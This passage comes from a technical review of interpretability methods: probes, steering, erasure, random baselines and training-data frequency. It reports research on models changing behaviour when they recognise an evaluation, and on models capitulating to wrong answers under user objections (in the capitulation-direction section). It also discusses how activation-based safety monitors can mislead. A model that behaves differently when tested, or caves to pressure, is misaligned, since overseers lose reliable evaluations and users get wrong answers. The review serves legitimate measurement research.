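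Noël tested how well a meaningless direction would score by randomly swapping which prompt in each of Manek's pairs counted as positive. This resembles a control task, except that the random labels are used to build the direction. The meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, partly because taking the best of many layers, in whichever orientation works, gives even a random direction many chances to succeed. Chaudhary and colleagues' result held up better, though under a narrower check. Correcting for the choice of the best layer reduced their correlation with model size only from 0.60 to 0.56.

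*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with prompts matched for length. Probes trained in the usual way did not separate "being evaluated" from "looking like a benchmark". A benchmark's layout caused this error, but changes in genre or formality did not. As in Klein's experiments, it helped to separate the nuisance from the concept in the training data. When format was independent of context, the probes stopped depending on format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes this kind of training as recovering a genuine signal about context.

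Some recent studies use more carefully controlled prompts. The 16 prompt pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) match in style, length and topic, and none come from the datasets used for testing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes on one model, including mean differences built from 1, 4 and 16 pairs. Using several pairs can average out some quirks of wording, but a combined score doesn't show how much the result depends on those quirks.

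Noël's findings concern the measurement, and models may well recognise tests even if this score can't rank them. One researcher also wrote the framings, so the range might differ with other researchers' prompts. The problem also arises outside evaluation awareness. When van der Ben and colleagues repeated the study of emotion vectors, the result for arousal depended on which model had written the stories.

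### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time tested so many small brain regions that some predicted the emotional situations by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from this study and reports a similar result for probing. A probe on a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

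The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many random networks of the same design. If $B$ random networks are tested and $r$ of them score at least as high as the trained one, the probability of such a result without training is estimated as

$$p = \frac{1 + r}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Earlier studies, such as those of Stable Diffusion and Othello, also used untrained networks as a baseline, but comparing against a set of them shows how much the baseline varies.

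*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three concepts, each with 100 random networks. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers differed significantly. In the third test, probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random networks in this test kept the trained word embeddings, and only the layers above were random. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 when the embeddings were passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the network.

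Success on the sentiment task is poor evidence that a network has learned anything. A random network also turns different words into different vectors, so the average of a review's word vectors records much of its vocabulary, and vocabulary alone predicts sentiment quite well. BERT may still represent sentiment. Its advantage over random networks grew in later layers, so a harder task or more examples might have revealed a difference.

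What the comparison can show depends on which weights the researcher randomises. If all the weights are random, a higher score for the trained network means that training made the concept easier to read. If the word embeddings are kept, a higher score means that the later layers added something to the embeddings. Neither comparison would have revealed that Klein's service probes mixed opinions of service with opinions of food. A trained network represents both, so a probe that mixes them can easily beat one on a random network.

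### Predicting activations from known features

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much of an activation a concept accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the usual procedure. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from known features, such as the speaker, the speech sounds and the words, using ridge regression. Its error is the share of the variation in the activations that it leaves unexplained:

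$$\text{UV} = 1 - R^2$$

To measure what a feature contributes, the researchers remove it, refit the regression and see how much the error rises. Suppose all the features together leave 40% of the variation unexplained. If that figure rises to 42% without the speaker and 50% without the speech sounds, the sounds contribute more. Both numbers are shares of the same variation, so they can be compared directly, unlike the accuracies of two ordinary probes.

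In wav2vec2, a model trained on recorded speech, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. In the encoding probe, however, speech sounds contributed more than the speaker at every layer. After the model was trained further to identify speakers, its top layers contained almost nothing except the speaker's identity. Ordinary probes could still partly recover speech sounds from those layers, although the sounds explained almost none of the variation.

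The method can also separate correlated features. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a grammar probe may succeed by recognising words. Shen and colleagues included both grammar and word vectors in their regression for BERT. Removing the words increased the error more, but removing the grammar increased it too, so the activations contained grammatical information that the word vectors did not supply. The word vectors were the same in every context, so some of the increase from removing the grammar may have occurred because grammatical features captured shades of meaning that depend on the sentence.

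If two features always occur together, removing either one from the regression changes nothing, because the other takes its place, so the encoding probe would give both a contribution of zero. The probe therefore still needs examples in which the features differ. Its results also depend on how many numbers describe each feature. A concept with a small contribution can still be important, since a model's output can depend heavily on a direction that accounts for little of the variation.

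### Checks for a new probe

These methods miss different problems, so a researcher needs several of them. For example, a researcher might suspect that a probe for ambition partly detects business vocabulary. The best remedy is to balance the training data so that business settings are equally common in ambitious and unambitious sentences. If that isn't possible, the researcher could use Klein's selection rule to compare candidate probes on sentences about ambitious gardeners and unambitious executives.

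Edited texts would then show how much the probe's score still depends on the other concept. The researcher could move an ambitious character from a company to a chess club and compare the change in score with the gap between ambitious and unambitious sentences. Replacing neutral words with synonyms would show how much the score moves when a similar edit leaves the meaning unchanged. Reporting the typical size of the changes as well as their average would help, because changes in opposite directions cancel in the average.

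A classifier that only counts words shows whether the test set is too easy, and twenty random networks show whether training made a difference. To compare ambition across models, the researcher should repeat the whole procedure with several sets of instructions for generating the sentences and report every score. Noël's estimate of about nine is a starting point, but it comes from a different concept and may not carry over.

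The hardest nuisances to test are those nobody has thought of. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest looking for them in a probe's false positives, the examples it labels as having a concept when they don't. They collected fifty false positives for a concept and trained a second probe to detect them. This second probe is designed to respond to things that merely accompany the concept, and comparing it with the original showed that accurate probes often relied heavily on such things. If the concept were ambition, a researcher might find that many false positives mention money or competition, and could then test the effect of each with edits.

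The acceptable amount of dependence varies with the probe's purpose. Among the probes in Klein's study that separated surgeons from nurses equally well, even the least gender-sensitive one in Qwen shifted by 9% of the gap between the two occupations when only the person's gender changed. That would hardly matter for finding the layer where occupation is easiest to read, but it would bias any comparison between men and women.

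## Interventions that test whether the model uses the concept

A probe can accurately track a concept that has no effect on what the model does. After "( [ {", for example, the next closing bracket must be "}". A model can predict this from the last open bracket alone, even if a probe can also read from its activations that three brackets are open. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* studied models trained on such sequences. Probes could read nesting depth, distances and the last open bracket, but interventions showed that these signals had different causal roles.

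### Removing a direction and adding one

To remove a concept, a researcher scales its direction to a length of 1, written $\hat w$, and subtracts the part of each activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (\hat w\cdot h)\,\hat w$$

If $\hat w$ is (0.6,0.8), the activation (5,5) has a score of 7. Subtracting $7\hat w$, which is (4.2,5.6), leaves (0.8,−0.6), which has a score of 0. The same procedure gives every other activation a score of 0, so later layers can no longer distinguish examples along this direction. If the model behaves as before, it did not need differences in this score for the task.

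To add the concept, the researcher moves the activation along the direction instead:

$$h' = h + a\hat w$$

With $a = 2$, the activation (5,5) becomes (6.2,6.6) and its score rises to 9. If the direction stands for sadness and the model now writes sadder text, later layers respond to the direction.

The two tests can give different results. If a model represents a concept in two places and either is enough on its own, removing one copy changes nothing, but adding to it may still change the output. The experiments with emotion vectors and rolling balls described earlier used addition, so they don't show how much the models depend on those directions when nobody intervenes.

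Almost any change to the activations could disrupt a model, so both tests need a control. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compares removing a probe's direction with removing random directions.

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues turned removal into a general test, which they called amnesic probing because the model "forgets" the removed property. They removed properties such as parts of speech from BERT's activations and measured how well it could still predict words. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the result as showing that a probe's performance on a property need not correlate with the property's importance for the task.

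### The best direction for reading and for steering

Both tests require a choice of direction, and researchers often reuse the probe's. Sadeghi and Becker, whose finding that probing and steering favour different directions came up at the start, tested this choice with a whole family of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\Sigma_W$ records how the activations vary within each group. Suppose the mean difference is (2,2), and the two entries vary independently within each group, with variances of 4 and 1. The formula then divides each entry of the mean difference by its variance plus $\lambda$:

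$$w_\lambda \propto \left(\frac{2}{4+\lambda},\ \frac{2}{1+\lambda}\right)$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, this gives (0.5,2), the direction of the best linear classifier if both groups have the same bell-shaped spread. As $\lambda$ grows, the variances matter less and the direction approaches (1,1), the direction of the mean difference. Only the direction matters, because Sadeghi and Becker rescale every vector to the same length.

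The classifier gives the first entry little weight because that entry is noisy. The standard deviation within each group is 2.24 along both (0.5,2) and (1,1), but the groups' average scores differ by 5 along (0.5,2) and by only 4 along (1,1). The AUROC is 0.94 for (0.5,2) and 0.90 for (1,1).

Steering instead aims to turn a typical activation without the concept into a typical one with it, which requires adding 2 to both entries. Adding (0.5, 2) moves the second entry all the way but the first only a quarter of the way. The noise in the first entry makes it less useful for reading the concept, but doesn't change how far the concept moves it.

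Measuring each entry's covariance with the classifier's score also recovers the mean difference. In the example, if both groups are equally common, each entry has a covariance of 4.5 with the score, so the covariances point along (1,1), even though the classifier gives the second entry four times as much weight. Haufe and colleagues described this distinction in 2014 for brain-imaging data, where researchers were similarly tempted to read a classifier's weights as a map of brain activity.

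None of this guarantees that a model's later layers respond to the mean difference, so Sadeghi and Becker tested whether they do in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The truthfulness test used true and false answers from the question set TruthfulQA, and steering passed if it made the true answer more likely relative to the best false one. The sentiment test used restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, and steering passed if it favoured words such as "great" over words such as "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

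A direction could win such a contest just by disturbing the model more. They therefore compared all directions at the same side effect, which they measured on a set $N$ of 200 neutral sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence $K$ measures how far the model's next-token predictions with steering, $p_T$, depart from its predictions without it, $p_0$, and is zero if the two are identical. The steering effect of each direction was estimated at the strength that would bring $K$ to a small value, the same for all directions.

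Probes worked best when $\lambda$ was close to the average variance within the groups, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, their AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was strongest at values of $\lambda$ at least ten times as large as those that were best for probing. For each model, the table shows the steering effect of the direction with $\lambda$ equal to the average variance, as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

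| Concept and model | Different texts for probing and steering | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% |

In the main experiment, the sentiment probe's input was up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24. Once the texts matched, the probe's direction steered sentiment much less well. The figure for Gemma was 130% because matching the texts cut the mean difference's own effect to about a third, so the probe's direction was compared with a weaker baseline. Even for Gemma, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

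Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. The best steering directions lay further toward the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although in four of the 59 the ranges of near-best directions overlapped. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference did not steer toward the truth. Neighbouring layers of one model tend to give similar results, so this is much weaker evidence than 59 independent successes. But when they rotated the activations instead of adding to them, the same ordering appeared in the four cases where rotation could reach the same side effect.

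The pattern was mostly what we would expect if only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference had an effect. In the example, a push along (0.5,2) would then be 86% as effective as an equally long push along (1,1), because the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.86. Near the best probes in the real models, the similarity was only 0.25 to 0.46. Predictions based on this assumption correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or higher in all six cases.

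### Carrying a direction to another model

Different models have different activation spaces, so a direction found in one must be mapped into another's space before it can be used there. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on 12,800 neutral texts, without using concept labels.

Rescaling activations changes probes and steering directions in opposite ways, so they need different translations. The researchers used the map from the first model to the second to translate steering directions, and the map from the second to the first to translate probes.

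The translated probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probes. The translated mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the second model's own mean differences. In 11 of 12 cases, this share was smaller than the probe's. The cases are six ordered pairs of models for each of two concepts, so each model appears in eight of them.

Part of the gap also comes from using AUROC, which changes little near its maximum. When the researchers measured the distance between the groups' scores in standard deviations, the probes kept 65 to 79% and did better than steering in only 9 of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering effect. The tendency is therefore plausible but weaker than the first percentages suggest.

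### Readable directions with no effect

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six language models from the Pythia family at eight points in training. Logistic regression probes read the relevant variable with an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the first point onward. Xun then added each probe's direction to the activations, measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed, and compared this with the effect of adding random directions of the same length.

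In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. Of the other five, the intervention made the answers worse in four and better in one. About two of 48 would fall outside that range by chance. Stronger interventions did not help in the 43 null cases.

Xun concludes that a good probe does not imply a useful steering direction. The models may still have used the variable, because Xun steered along a classifier's direction, the kind that Sadeghi and Becker found to work poorly. Steering along the mean difference might have had an effect.

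*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) shows that the result can depend on which direction is removed. It examined 25 prompts on which the language model Minerva-7B suppressed the true answer. Removing the probe's direction restored the true answer on none of them, but removing the direction for the false answer's token restored it on 11. An experiment that removed only the probe's direction would have suggested that this kind of intervention could not change the answers.

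A null result also means little if the intervention itself does not work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) checked for this by first pushing activations toward a different answer at the position where the model gives its answer. A working method should have changed some answers there, but this one changed none of 400. Under a rule they had set beforehand, the researchers drew no conclusion about whether the model used the information.

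### Probe quality and the capitulation direction

A null result can also come from a poorly estimated direction. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked language models trivia questions, then replied to correct answers with objections such as "That doesn't sound right to me." The models sometimes switched to a wrong answer, which they call capitulation.

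Their direction was the mean difference between the activations that preceded the two outcomes. They calculated it within each question and then averaged over questions, so that it would not just separate hard questions from easy ones. Before collecting data, they decided that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 on held-out questions and a clearly better score than with shuffled labels. Of eight models, only the three with at least 7 billion parameters met both conditions.

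They then removed the direction at every layer in three models and repeated the conversations with questions not used to fit the direction.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Switched to a wrong answer before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

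All three directions were statistically significant when compared with shuffled labels, but only removing the strongest had a detectable effect, preventing about a quarter of the switches. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, not its statistical significance, predicts its causal relevance.

Three models are too few to establish such a rule. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its direction may have had as large an effect as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama result rules out an effect of that size, but 13% of Llama's replies in that experiment fell into repetitive loops. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, had an AUROC of 0.720 and would have been a useful test, but the researchers postponed running it to save money.

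With enough examples, a direction can do significantly better than a shuffled-label baseline while aligning only roughly with the concept, and removing it may leave most of the concept in place. Aamir and Bin Adil fitted the Qwen2.5-1.5B direction to only 61 questions that produced both outcomes, so its low AUROC may reflect a poor estimate of the direction as much as a weak representation in the model.

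Their direction may also mix capitulation with the tone of the objection. Each question came with one objection of each type, such as an appeal to an expert or an expression of distress, so the two outcomes for a question always followed objections of different types. The researchers therefore fitted separate directions within each type. These all had a positive cosine similarity with the main direction, from 0.28 to 0.81, so the main direction is unlikely to reflect only tone, but tone could still influence it.

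### Tracing what a probe reads

Removing a direction shows whether it matters, but not which parts of the model produce or use it. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced the computations behind probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They replaced the model's feed-forward layers with an approximation made of sparse features, only a few of which are active at once, which let them follow each feature's contribution through the model.

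Other researchers had used such tracing to explain why a model predicts a particular token. Palit and colleagues also traced the probe's score. In their example, a harassment report quotes a toxic message, and the model might continue the report with "removed". Tracing that word would not explain how the model recognised the message as toxic.

For each prompt, they found the features that contributed to the probe's score and those that contributed to the next token. They then removed the features that were only in the first set, those only in the second, or those in both. The table shows the average probe score and how often the predicted token changed in Gemma-2-2B.

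| Features removed | Toxicity score | Token changed | Truthfulness score | Token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's circuit | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the output's circuit | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses separable mechanisms to represent a concept and to produce its output. For toxicity, removing the probe's features more than halved the score without changing any predicted tokens. A safety monitor that reads toxicity from the activations could therefore accurately detect something that does not affect the next word.

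The separation is partial, however. The shared features had the largest effect on both probe scores, and their effect on the truthfulness score was more than three times that of the features found only in the truthfulness probe's circuit. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing those truthfulness-only features did not change the truthfulness score.

Part of the result also follows from how the features were selected. Features found only in the output's circuit were selected because they affect the next token and do not noticeably affect the probe, so removing them should have roughly this result. The test also covers only one token, and recognising toxicity might leave the next word unchanged but affect whether the model condemns the message two sentences later.

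### Which concept caused the effect

Even a successful intervention does not show which concept is responsible. Logical validity is a good example, because people and language models both confuse it with plausibility. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is believable. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, even though its conclusion is true.

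In *When Decodability Is Not Enough* (2026), Sudheendra and Srivastava treat the representation of validity, its dissociation from behaviour, and causal tests separately. Causal tests alone can mislead here because the directions for validity and plausibility are closely aligned in language models. Adding a vector for either concept biases a model's judgements of the other. A researcher who uses a vector labelled "validity" to change a model's judgements of validity could therefore be changing how believable the conclusions seem.

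*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) tests whether a steering vector's effect is specific to its concept by comparing rival vectors on the same measure. For instance, if a vector for rule-based ethics makes a model mention duties more often, the researcher checks whether a vector for consequence-based ethics has an equal effect. If it does, the first vector's effect is not specific to rules. The vectors for competing frameworks turned out to be interchangeable, as the title states.

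A broader standard requires an intervention on one attribute to leave the others unchanged. The sparse autoencoder features in the grammar experiments often failed this standard because changing one feature also changed unrelated concepts. Applied strictly, the standard would be too demanding for some real concepts. For example, making a character more desperate should also make the character less calm.

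An added vector could also make a few associated words more likely without affecting the model's planning. For claims about planning, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter requirement that an intervention affect both the future event and the text that prepares for it. If a direction represents a planned betrayal, adding it should make the betrayal more likely and the earlier scenes more suspicious.

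### Side effects and unnatural activations

An intervention can produce activations that the model would never produce on its own, and the model's response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally works. In the example with a mean difference of (2,2), suppose the average activation without the concept is (0,0). Adding the mean difference three times gives (6,6). When the concept is present, the second entry normally averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, so a value of 6 is four standard deviations above average.

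Removal has the same problem, because a score of zero may not be neutral. In the earlier toy network, with $b = 0$, the sad sentences scored 11 and 21 and the neutral ones 5 and 1. Setting every score to 0 puts all four sentences below the normal range. Using the overall average, 9.5, would remove the difference between the groups just as well and stay closer to ordinary values.

Another remedy is to copy an activation from one real run of the model into another, but even this can create an unfamiliar combination. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports such an experiment on a small model trained on artificial data with eight hidden states. In one version, 73.4% of the outputs followed the copied activations and 25.0% followed the rest of the input. The remaining 1.6%, only one of the 64 pairs of examples, matched neither, which the paper takes as a sign of an unnatural activation.

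Steering with random directions helps separate the effect of a concept from the effect of disturbing the model. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward "unknown", the models declined to answer more of the questions they would otherwise have got wrong with low confidence. The increase was 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions with the same side effect produced increases of 7, 9 and 1 points respectively, so steering in almost any direction would have produced a small part of the effect.

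Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that equal side effects on neutral text don't guarantee equal disruption on the task itself, but they checked that their result didn't depend on the chosen strength. With side effects from a quarter to four times the original, the strongest steering directions still lay closer to the mean difference than the typical best probe.

### Concepts that survive removal

If the model behaves normally after a removal, the concept may still be there. In the example with variances of 4 and 1, removing the classifier's direction, (0.5, 2), leaves only differences along the perpendicular direction, (4, −1). The groups' averages still differ by 6 along it, with a standard deviation of 8.1, so a new probe would have an AUROC of 0.70.

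One solution, published by Ravfogel and colleagues in 2020, is to train a new probe after each removal and repeat until no probe succeeds. In the example, the second round would remove (4,−1) and leave nothing of the activation, so the model would perform badly whether or not it had used the concept.

Removing the mean difference, (1,1), works better here. It makes the two groups' averages identical, so no linear probe can separate the groups, and it leaves everything along (1,−1) unchanged. The erasure method LEACE also makes the averages identical, but changes the activations as little as possible.

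Erasing what linear probes can read may leave information that later layers can use, because those layers are nonlinear. For example, the activations for examples with and without the concept could have the same average but different spreads. Researchers can look for this information by training a nonlinear probe on the altered activations. Later layers may also recompute the concept from other information, which is why Aamir and Bin Adil removed their direction at every layer.

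Completely removing one concept can also remove information about concepts that overlap with it. In the biographies that Naowarat and colleagues studied, erasing a person's profession also made gender harder to detect. If a model then got worse at predicting the next word, the missing information about gender could be part of the reason.

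## How concepts arise from training data

Researchers can find out when a concept becomes readable by fitting probes to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. To find out which data produced the concept, they have to count, trace or change the training examples.

### Concept Energy

Probes on successive checkpoints give a learning curve for a concept, but the curve doesn't show whether the training objective was still acting on that concept at a given point in training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this called Concept Energy and applies it to the language models Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B at 19 checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000.

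The study covered 12 concepts. Five were lexical statistics, such as how common a token is and how likely it is to follow the previous token. Four were syntactic: part of speech and three properties of a word's place in the grammar of its sentence. Three were semantic: the type of a named entity (person, organisation or place), the broad class of a noun's meaning (such as "person"), and the broad class of a verb's meaning (such as "motion").

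For each concept, layer and checkpoint, they fitted a linear probe and took the subspace that its weights span. For a number such as token frequency, this is a single direction. For the 16 parts of speech, it has 15 dimensions. They then calculated the gradient $g$ of the prediction loss, which records how fast the loss would change if each entry of the activation changed slightly. The share of the squared gradient that lies in the concept's subspace is

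$$\pi = \frac{\sum \lVert U^\top g\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g\rVert^2}$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, and the sums run over thousands of positions in Wikipedia text. A random subspace with $k$ of the activation's $d$ dimensions would contain a share of $k/d$ on average, so they measure the excess as

$$\text{OE} = \log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

To correct for what a probe can achieve just by identifying words, they subtract the same quantity for a probe trained on a control task:

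$$\text{Concept Energy} = \text{OE}_{\text{real}} - \text{OE}_{\text{control}}$$

Activations in Pythia-410M have 1,024 entries, so a random 15-dimensional subspace would contain about 1.5% of the squared gradient. If the part-of-speech subspace contained four times that share and the control subspace twice, their OE values would be 2 and 1, and the Concept Energy would be 1. The measured Concept Energy for parts of speech was smaller, with a median of 0.38 from step 64 onward, which means that the part-of-speech subspace contained about 1.3 times as much of the squared gradient as the control subspace.

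The first peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B. This suggests that the loss becomes sensitive to a concept's directions before the concept becomes easy to read. But about 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and the first of several peaks will tend to be early. Wang and colleagues also tried two other ways of dating the energy. The table shows how many concepts had an energy date before, at about the same time as, or after the steepest rise in selectivity.

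| Date used for Concept Energy | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| First peak | 11 before, 1 same, 0 after | 9 before, 2 same, 1 after |
| Highest peak | 8 before, 2 same, 2 after | 7 before, 3 same, 2 after |
| Half of all positive energy accumulated | 4 before, 5 same, 3 after | 4 before, 5 same, 3 after |

The last measure shows hardly any order. The repeated peaks may be more informative. In one layer of Pythia-1B, the energy for token frequency peaked early, fell, and then rose again to a high level at the end of training. A researcher who saw only a probe's score level off might conclude that training had stopped affecting the concept.

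A high value means small changes along the concept's directions would affect the loss more than changes in most other directions. It does not show that the weight updates were making the concept easier to read, and Wang and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the model uses the concept. The subspace can also include nuisance attributes because it comes from a probe.

To study subject-verb agreement in Pythia-410M, a probe read a sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. The probe's selectivity rose fastest around step 297, and the energy peaked around step 357, too close together to tell which came first. The model's preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones improved fastest later, around step 1,414. Part of this delay may come from a shortcut in the probe, because a classifier that saw only the last word before the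 verb was right 84.7% of the time. The probe reached 93% accuracy only after about 1,000 steps.

A concept can remain readable by probes after it stops describing the model's output. Pythia-410M's predictions came closest to plain token frequencies at training step 256 and then moved away from them, but probes could still read the frequencies about as well as before.

### Memorising before abstracting

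A model can do well on a task before it learns the general pattern behind the task. An and colleagues, whose experiments on transferring a grammar to new words were described earlier, saved a copy of the language model T5 after every 1,000 steps of training on the first artificial language. They tested each copy on new sentences in that language, then trained it on the second language and tested it again.

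T5 reached 90% of its eventual score on the first language about 48,000 steps before it did so on the second. The researchers call this sequence "memorize-then-abstract". In between, T5 presumably relied on combinations of particular words, which did not help with a new vocabulary. The early copies' scores on the second language fluctuated a lot, so the length of the gap is uncertain. Because T5 had already learned from ordinary text, the result concerns how a trained model picks up a new grammar, and grammar may first arise in some other way.

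### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not elicit

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found that some small image generators could combine two concepts before ordinary prompts made them do so. They trained diffusion models on tiny pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then prompted them for small blue circles, which were absent from the training data. They used a separate classifier to judge the colour and size of the results.

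They plotted the results in a "concept space" with one axis for each concept, so that a model traces a path through it during training. They also defined the signal for a concept $z_i$ as

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

Here $G$ is the process that turns a list of concept values $z$ into a picture, so the signal measures how much the picture changes when only that concept changes. Making the red and blue more different strengthened the colour signal, and the models learned colour in fewer steps. The same was true of size. When size had the stronger signal, a model prompted for a small blue circle at first drew something close to a small red one, and later in training its output shifted suddenly toward blue.

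Park, Okawa and colleagues suspected that the models could already combine the concepts at this turn. They tested this at successive checkpoints by adding the component for "blue" to the vector that represents the prompt inside the model and, separately, by exaggerating the colour values in the prompt itself. Both methods reliably produced small blue circles from about step 6,000 in all five runs. Ordinary prompts needed about 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in the others.

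When the researchers copied the prompt-reading module from a successful finished model into earlier checkpoints, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same step as the interventions. The copied module can't have supplied the whole ability, because copying it into even earlier checkpoints did not work. Training after step 6,000 seems mainly to have connected the prompt to something the model could already do.

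In a repeat of the test on photographs of celebrities, the training data contained no women with hats. Interventions on the model's activations could produce pictures of women with hats from about step 500,000, but ordinary prompts still did not after 2 million steps. Testing with prompts alone can therefore make an ability seem to arise later than it did, or miss it. In 2024, the idea that this is common in large models was still only a hypothesis, since most of the evidence came from models with two or three concepts that varied independently.

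### Frequency in the training text

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked why language models represent some kinds of fact linearly but not others. For each of 24 relations, such as a country and its capital, they counted how often the subject and object, such as "France" and "Paris", appeared in the same stretch of training text. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, they searched about 2 trillion tokens in the batches used in training.

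A relation counts as linear here if a single matrix $W$ and vector $b$ take the activation $s$ of any subject to the activation $o$ from which the model predicts the object:

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

The researchers estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples of each relation. They tested the resulting map by using it to edit a subject's activation. For example, an edit succeeded if it made the model name the guitar instead of the trumpet as Miles Davis's instrument.

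The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and objects appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 for the object's. Average success exceeded 90% once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Whether a model reached that number early or late in training made little difference, so training time is unlikely to be the main cause of success.

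A model can also correctly recall facts that it does not represent in this way. Given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but only 44% of the edits succeeded. Each star and its constellation had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues measured frequency but did not change it. Relations that people write about often, such as countries and their largest cities, may be easier to represent for other reasons too. To show that frequency is the cause, someone would have to train models on text in which the same facts appear more or less often.

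Linear maps can also be used to roughly estimate how often objects occur in training text. A regression fitted to OLMo's linear maps estimated these counts for GPT-J's training text to within a factor of ten 65% of the time. A regression that used only the model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to correct answers was that close 42% of the time, and always guessing the average was that close 31%. Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times, but the regression on linear maps estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's.

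### Shapes that word counts predict

Some theories derive the whole arrangement of a group of concepts from word counts. They start with programs such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, describe these counts by a matrix with the entries

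$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear close together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies. An entry is positive if two words appear together more often than chance. The word vectors come from the eigenvectors of $M$, which are the vectors that $M$ only stretches or shrinks. Each coordinate of the word vectors is one eigenvector of length 1, multiplied by the square root of its stretching factor.

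For a simple example, take the four seasons, and suppose the entry is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0&1\\ 1&2&1&0\\ 0&1&2&1\\ 1&0&1&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

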